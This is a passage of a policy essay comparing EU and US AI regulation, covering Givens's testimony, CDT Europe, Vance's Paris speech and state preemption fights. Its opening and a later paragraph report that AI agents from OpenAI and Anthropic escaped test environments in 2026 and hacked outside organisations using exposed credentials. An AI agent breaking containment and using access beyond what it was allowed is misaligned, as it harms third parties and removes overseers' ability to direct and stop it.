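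It is less clear that these cases count as loss of control. Anirudh Dinesh, in Reboot Democracy's *The Halitosis of Our Times*, blames human decisions. OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards that would have detected the intrusions, and its agents found login details that someone had left exposed online. This is a fair objection to stories about machines with a will of their own, but a poor reason to take the risk off a list, because providers can fix careless containment and regulators can check for it. The final Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Agents that hack outside organisations during a test are not under reliable direction, even if their developers could still have shut them down.

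The evidence on weapons has changed less. Hendrix (2026), in *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?*, collects press reports that military and militant users had turned to Anthropic's model, and that the company had blocked a possible attempt to make biological weapons. These reports show that people want such help, but not that a model gave anyone something they could not have found elsewhere, which was what CDT Europe had asked.

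In fairness, CDT Europe was writing about "current or imminent models", and OpenAI's disclosure came about twenty months later. But ranking risks by existing evidence can leave companies too little time to prepare. A company needs secure test environments before its first serious incident, and they may take a year or more to build. Under the final Code, signatories are supposed to extrapolate from how models are developing, which suits a fast-moving risk better.

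None of this weakens the evidence on bias or privacy. It also does little to weaken CDT Europe's request, by March 2025, that rights risks get the same compulsory treatment as the other four, because that request does not depend on hacking being speculative. The op-ed, however, contrasted present harms with "theoretical or long-term existential risks". It is unclear whether CDT Europe has revised its view since the incidents, as its submission, its March critique and the op-ed all predate them.

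### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now fine a model provider up to 3% of its yearly sales. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the summer's incidents as the first test of its enforcement powers. OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, writes Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing the same report.

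Virkkunen confirmed on 14 October that the Office had begun enforcing the rules, but she did not name any company. She mentioned issues of security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models, but not discrimination or privacy, although monitoring could reveal harms of those kinds.

Stanciuc writes that Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission might open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

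A formal case would have to overcome the Act's exemption for research. Both companies' agents escaped during testing, so some lawyers think the Act does not cover the incidents. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could instead treat them as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Code supports that approach because it commits signatories to assessing risks while a model is still in development, and both companies had committed to sign it. But the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act's scope. If the lawyers are right, the Act leaves the safety of such tests largely to the developer.

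## How Givens compares Europe and the United States

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that may face formal proceedings in Brussels, are both American, and the United States has no federal law like the AI Act. The lack of such a law doesn't mean that America leaves AI unregulated. A comparison with Europe has to consider separately whether the rules are binding, whether one law or many contain them, and which harms they address. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) recounts President Trump's demand for one federal standard in place of 50 state regimes. The EU also wants a single set of rules across its territory, but Trump wants his to be "minimally burdensome".

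Givens seldom compares European and American AI law directly. Most of her comments on AI law have been to American lawmakers about American law, so readers have to infer her view of Europe largely from what she asks for in the United States.

### Binding rules, spread over several laws

Givens wants binding rules. In her written evidence to a Senate committee in March 2023, *Testimony of Alexandra Reeve Givens* (2023), she praised a voluntary guide to managing AI risk from NIST, the US standards agency. She also spoke well of two bills that would require developers of high-risk systems to disclose how their tools work, test them and share the analysis with an outside regulator. She called this approach "not a solve-all".

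By October she had taken a firmer position. In a paper for a Senate forum on innovation, *Statement of Alexandra Reeve Givens* (2023), she asked Congress to write risk management into law and to make companies repeat their assessments wherever a system is in use. She warned against letting them "simply self-certify compliance with a vague set of standards". She has not applied this warning to European law herself, but Europe's fundamental rights impact assessment might not satisfy her, since deployers carry it out themselves.

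Givens argues that any AI legislation should contain baseline protections for civil rights, privacy and data security, and that congressional committees should then add laws for particular sectors and uses. Meanwhile, she wants agencies such as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to enforce the laws they already have. For example, a vendor that oversells a hiring tool may be committing an unfair and deceptive trade practice, and a tool that disadvantages a protected group may violate civil rights law.

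Existing law is attractive because it can be used without waiting for Congress. But, as Givens also described, job applicants often don't know that software assessed them, so they have little reason to complain. Existing law therefore needs new disclosure duties to work well. Her mix of existing law and new rules has a parallel in Europe, where the AI Act operates alongside the GDPR, equality law and product-safety law.

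Neither document mentions the AI Act. At the March hearing, another witness, the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, told senators that Europe was adopting responsible practices developed in America (transcript, Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). It is unclear whether Givens thinks Congress should copy the Act.

### The harms she puts first

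Her March testimony focused on decisions about jobs, housing, credit and public benefits. In one case she cited, a researcher answered part of an automated English-language job interview in German, and the software still rated her personality a 73% match for the job. A psychologist working with the vendor explained that the algorithm had inferred personality traits from her voice.

Another case was MiDAS, a system that Michigan used from 2013 to 2015 to look for fraud in unemployment claims. It wrongly classified between 20,000 and 40,000 people's applications as fraudulent. Some of them had their wages garnished or went bankrupt. Givens noted that government programmes in the Netherlands, Britain and Australia had gone wrong in similar ways, so she treats this as a problem the United States shares with other countries.

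The MiDAS case also shows that some existing American law applied. Claimants sued, partly over their right to due process, and Michigan agreed to a $20 million settlement after seven years of litigation. Courts in Idaho, Arkansas, Oregon and West Virginia ruled against faulty tools that helped decide who received care at home. But a lawsuit comes after the damage, and the Michigan settlement, spread over everyone MiDAS wrongly flagged, would come to between $500 and $1,000 each, which would do little for someone who had gone bankrupt.

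When asked at the hearing about AI with human-like general intelligence, Givens declined to say how likely it was. She said such systems would raise many of today's problems, "simply supercharged", and that government had to get the fundamentals right first. Her argument makes sense, because an agency that cannot audit a CV tool is unlikely to cope with anything more powerful. It works less well for different kinds of danger, because a regulator learns little from auditing CV tools about how to contain an agent that breaks out of a test environment, as agents from OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026.

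However, she has not dismissed such dangers. Her October statement gave the biosecurity and national security risks of frontier models (the most advanced ones) as an example of what Congress could legislate on. A year later, CDT Europe was more doubtful about the evidence for biological risks.

### What she asked of both governments

Givens came closest to setting out a transatlantic programme on 31 May 2023, when she spoke as an invited civil society delegate at the fourth meeting of the Trade and Technology Council (TTC), the forum for US-EU talks on technology and trade. Her audience included the US secretaries of state and commerce and Margrethe Vestager, the European Commission's executive vice-president. According to the text, *Remarks of Alexandra Reeve Givens* (2023), she began with the harms of generative AI: invented answers that people take for fact, personalised scams, and deepfakes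 used for harassment or to mislead voters. She said the tools made these existing harms cheaper, faster and more effective.

She then asked both governments not to let generative AI distract them from AI uses that already affect people's rights, such as hiring, public benefits decisions and police surveillance.

Her next request was about measuring risk. She said frameworks often cover only the harms that are easy to measure, so they give more weight to economic and physical harm than to harm to privacy, dignity and the right not to be stereotyped. An audit can count how many women a CV tool rejects, but it is much harder to measure how it affects someone when software judges her "emotional stability" from a quiz. Givens also wanted audits to be rigorous and free from capture by the industry being audited, and she warned against leaving the question to companies or technical standards bodies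 without ensuring they addressed rights.

At the TTC, Givens argued that the list of harms should not shrink to fit the methods currently available for measuring them. A regulator might object that it cannot enforce a limit on something nobody can measure, and that a company cannot know when it has done enough. Givens partly answers this objection in her Senate evidence, where she asks for public research into better methods.

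A TTC roadmap already called for the two sides to track emerging risks and incidents jointly. She also asked them to expand that tracking and share the findings with lawmakers and the public, because civil society and policymakers could not judge the risks of tools they knew so little about.

Last, and "perhaps most critically", she wanted the TTC to involve affected communities. She said that people who join AI governance discussions tend to be comfortable with technical subjects already, and that officials would have to invite others or go to them. The affected communities' knowledge was needed to identify risks and to decide which uses to rule out.

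None of these requests would have required the United States and the EU to pass the same law. Givens did not say which of the two was doing better.

The TTC also produced a plan for a voluntary EU-US code of conduct on AI, which the Commission presented as an interim measure until binding rules arrived. CDT Europe was wary of the code, and Ceraulo and Reis warned in July 2023 that some jurisdictions might never go beyond voluntary measures.

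That is roughly what has happened at the US federal level. Axios' *EU tech chief* reports that the Trump administration has a voluntary framework for reviewing some advanced models before release, under which officials may get access for up to 30 days. OpenAI submitted its Astra model, so a voluntary scheme can change what a company does. But the White House does not plan to publish the framework, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge the reviews. The transatlantic code did not necessarily take the place of an American law, since Congress might not have passed one anyway.

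### The argument over Vance's speech in Paris

On 11 February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris that restricting AI would unfairly benefit established companies and paralyse a very promising technology. He urged Europeans to look at AI "with optimism rather than trepidation". Givens had sat on the summit's steering committee. According to press coverage from Paris, she found it "stunning" that it was left to the Chinese to talk about safe and reliable AI.

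Her fuller reply appears in Nextgov's *Vance calls for more open AI policy at Paris summit* (2025). Vance had said that AI could improve people's well-being. Givens replied that this was "simply not possible without basic safeguards and accountability", because AI already helps determine who gets a job, a loan or a government service. She added that his "caricature of regulation" was out of touch with the businesses and users who would rely on these tools.

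In her October 2023 paper, Givens explains a step that a short press statement leaves out. A small business owner choosing a hiring tool has no good way to tell whether it discriminates, so the owner must either take the legal risk or do without. Used-car buyers have the same problem when they cannot tell a sound car from a bad one. Common standards would let makers of good tools prove that their tools are good, so more people would buy them.

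MiDAS is strong evidence for the claim that AI does not benefit everyone if it wrongly takes money or work from some of them. The evidence is weaker for the other claim, that safeguards make people more willing to use AI. In *Governments Want to Ease AI Regulation for Innovation, But Do Citizens Agree?*, Helberger, Morosoli and colleagues (2025) surveyed six countries and found that citizens did not favour deregulation. But that is about what people want from governments, and they may use a chatbot whether or not they get it.

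A survey of 9,000 people in nine countries points to a different motive. The political scientist Andreas Jungherr asked about military and police uses of AI and found that the best predictor of support was how much benefit people saw in AI generally. His findings appear in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *How Wide is the Atlantic?* (2026). "Not possible" is also too strong, since plenty of people get useful help from AI with a translation or a spreadsheet, whatever the law requires.

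Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, welcomed the speech. In *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, he argues that Europe has spent a quarter of a century imposing restrictive rules on digital companies, most recently the AI Act, and that these rules have reduced innovation and investment. He adds that if regulation weakens Western companies, China will fill the gap.

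Thierer is right that Europe trails, but he offers little evidence that regulation is the reason. GMF's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"*, which draws on a December 2025 study tour by American state lawmakers, lists other obstacles: fragmented capital markets, energy costs, difficulty keeping talent, and access to computing power and data. It also points out that the AI Act can hardly explain the lag when many of its provisions had not taken effect. When Thierer wrote, only the earliest provisions, such as the prohibitions, applied, and they had taken effect only days earlier.

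That answers Thierer on the AI Act, although investors can react to a law before it applies. It doesn't answer him on the older rules. GMF acknowledges that the Draghi report, a prominent 2024 study of European competitiveness, named regulation as a significant obstacle. Jungherr, who is German, regards the GDPR's compliance costs as a warning to other countries. The older rules have probably made Europe less competitive, though neither Thierer nor GMF shows by how much.

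Elon Musk went further when he told an audience at a G20 summit in September 2026 that new things in the EU are "generally default illegal". This is wrong as a description of the AI Act, because most AI systems can go on sale without a regulator's approval.

Givens can accept that rules cost money, because a rule could deter some investment in AI companies and still be worth having for the people those companies' products assess. Thierer mostly looks at the companies and technologies that Europe failed to produce, while Givens looks at the effects on applicants and claimants, so better figures on growth would settle only part of their disagreement.

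### State laws in America and second thoughts in Europe

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing laws against AI harms. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) opposed the ban in *CDT Continues to Oppose Federal Moratorium on State AI Laws* (2025). Givens told a meeting of privacy professionals that it could be seen as a ten-year "free pass", according to IAPP's *How proposed AI enforcement moratorium cuts into US state level powers*. She said states could not be denied the right to protect their citizens if people at the federal or harmonised level were not doing so.

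The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the Senate defeated the attempt that July. Trump then tried to pre-empt state laws by executive order on 11 December, as Arroyo (2025) reported in *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*. Supporters of pre-emption reasonably object to the cost of following many different laws. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) asks only for a temporary override of certain state laws while Congress develops a national framework. But Givens's objection applies fully to a temporary override too, because nothing guarantees that Congress will produce the framework before the override expires.

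California requires transparency from frontier AI developers and New York requires them to report incidents, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. Illinois has passed the first American law to require independent safety audits, which addresses a concern similar to the one Givens raised about self-certification. Virkkunen told Axios in September 2026 that the contrast between Europe and the United States was not "black and white", since American safeguards often come through the courts.

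Colorado's 2024 law was much closer to Givens's main concern, because it dealt with discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it. Jung writes that the US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, and that a federal court blocked enforcement within days of that. By June the state's lawmakers had advanced a narrower replacement, which the governor was expected to sign.

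Europe has also retreated in this area, since the AI Omnibus postponed the Act's duties on hiring and benefits systems. So the two sides have grown more alike, but mainly in their rules for the most advanced models. Both have stepped back from regulating the uses that Givens told the TTC not to lose sight of. For now, applicants rejected by a biased CV tool must rely mostly on older discrimination law in either place, although Europeans also have the GDPR.

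### What American lawmakers could borrow

Government Technology's *Europe's AI Act Adopted* reports that Lazaro Cabrera of CDT Europe offered American lawmakers some lessons at a panel in February 2024. She recommended putting human rights at the centre, as the Act does, and banning some practices outright, but warned that exceptions, such as those for remote biometric identification, could undermine the bans.

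The warning about exceptions applies easily to the United States. The advice about rights is harder to apply, because the EU's Charter makes privacy a fundamental right, while the United States treats privacy largely as consumer protection and has no general federal privacy statute. An American law would have to build on civil rights statutes and due process, as Givens's testimony did. Another speaker on the panel, David Morar of the Open Technology Institute, advised Congress to pass a privacy law first, which Givens had called an immediate step Congress could take.

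Morar also expected the AI Act to set the minimum standard for American rules, because companies would be complying with it anyway. That now looks doubtful. Joseph Dunne, a public policy researcher who spoke alongside Jungherr in 2026, thought the Act was unlikely to repeat the "Brussels effect", in which EU rules become the global default. Jungherr joked that the effect had always been "fan fiction".

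Congress will have to find its own compromise. Marwick (2026) writes in *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI* that the Democrats won sweeping victories in the November 2026 elections, and that many of the winners had campaigned against large technology companies. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) describes two possible bipartisan alliances, one to constrain AI development and the other to speed up adoption. In June, a Republican and a Democrat had already released a draft Great American AI Act, which would set national rules and pre-empt state ones.

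It is unclear whether Givens would accept such a trade. Her 2025 comments do not rule it out, since she objected to blocking the states from acting while nobody else was. A federal law would answer that objection if it required outside scrutiny of hiring and benefits systems, but not if it covered only frontier models and still overrode the states on everything else.
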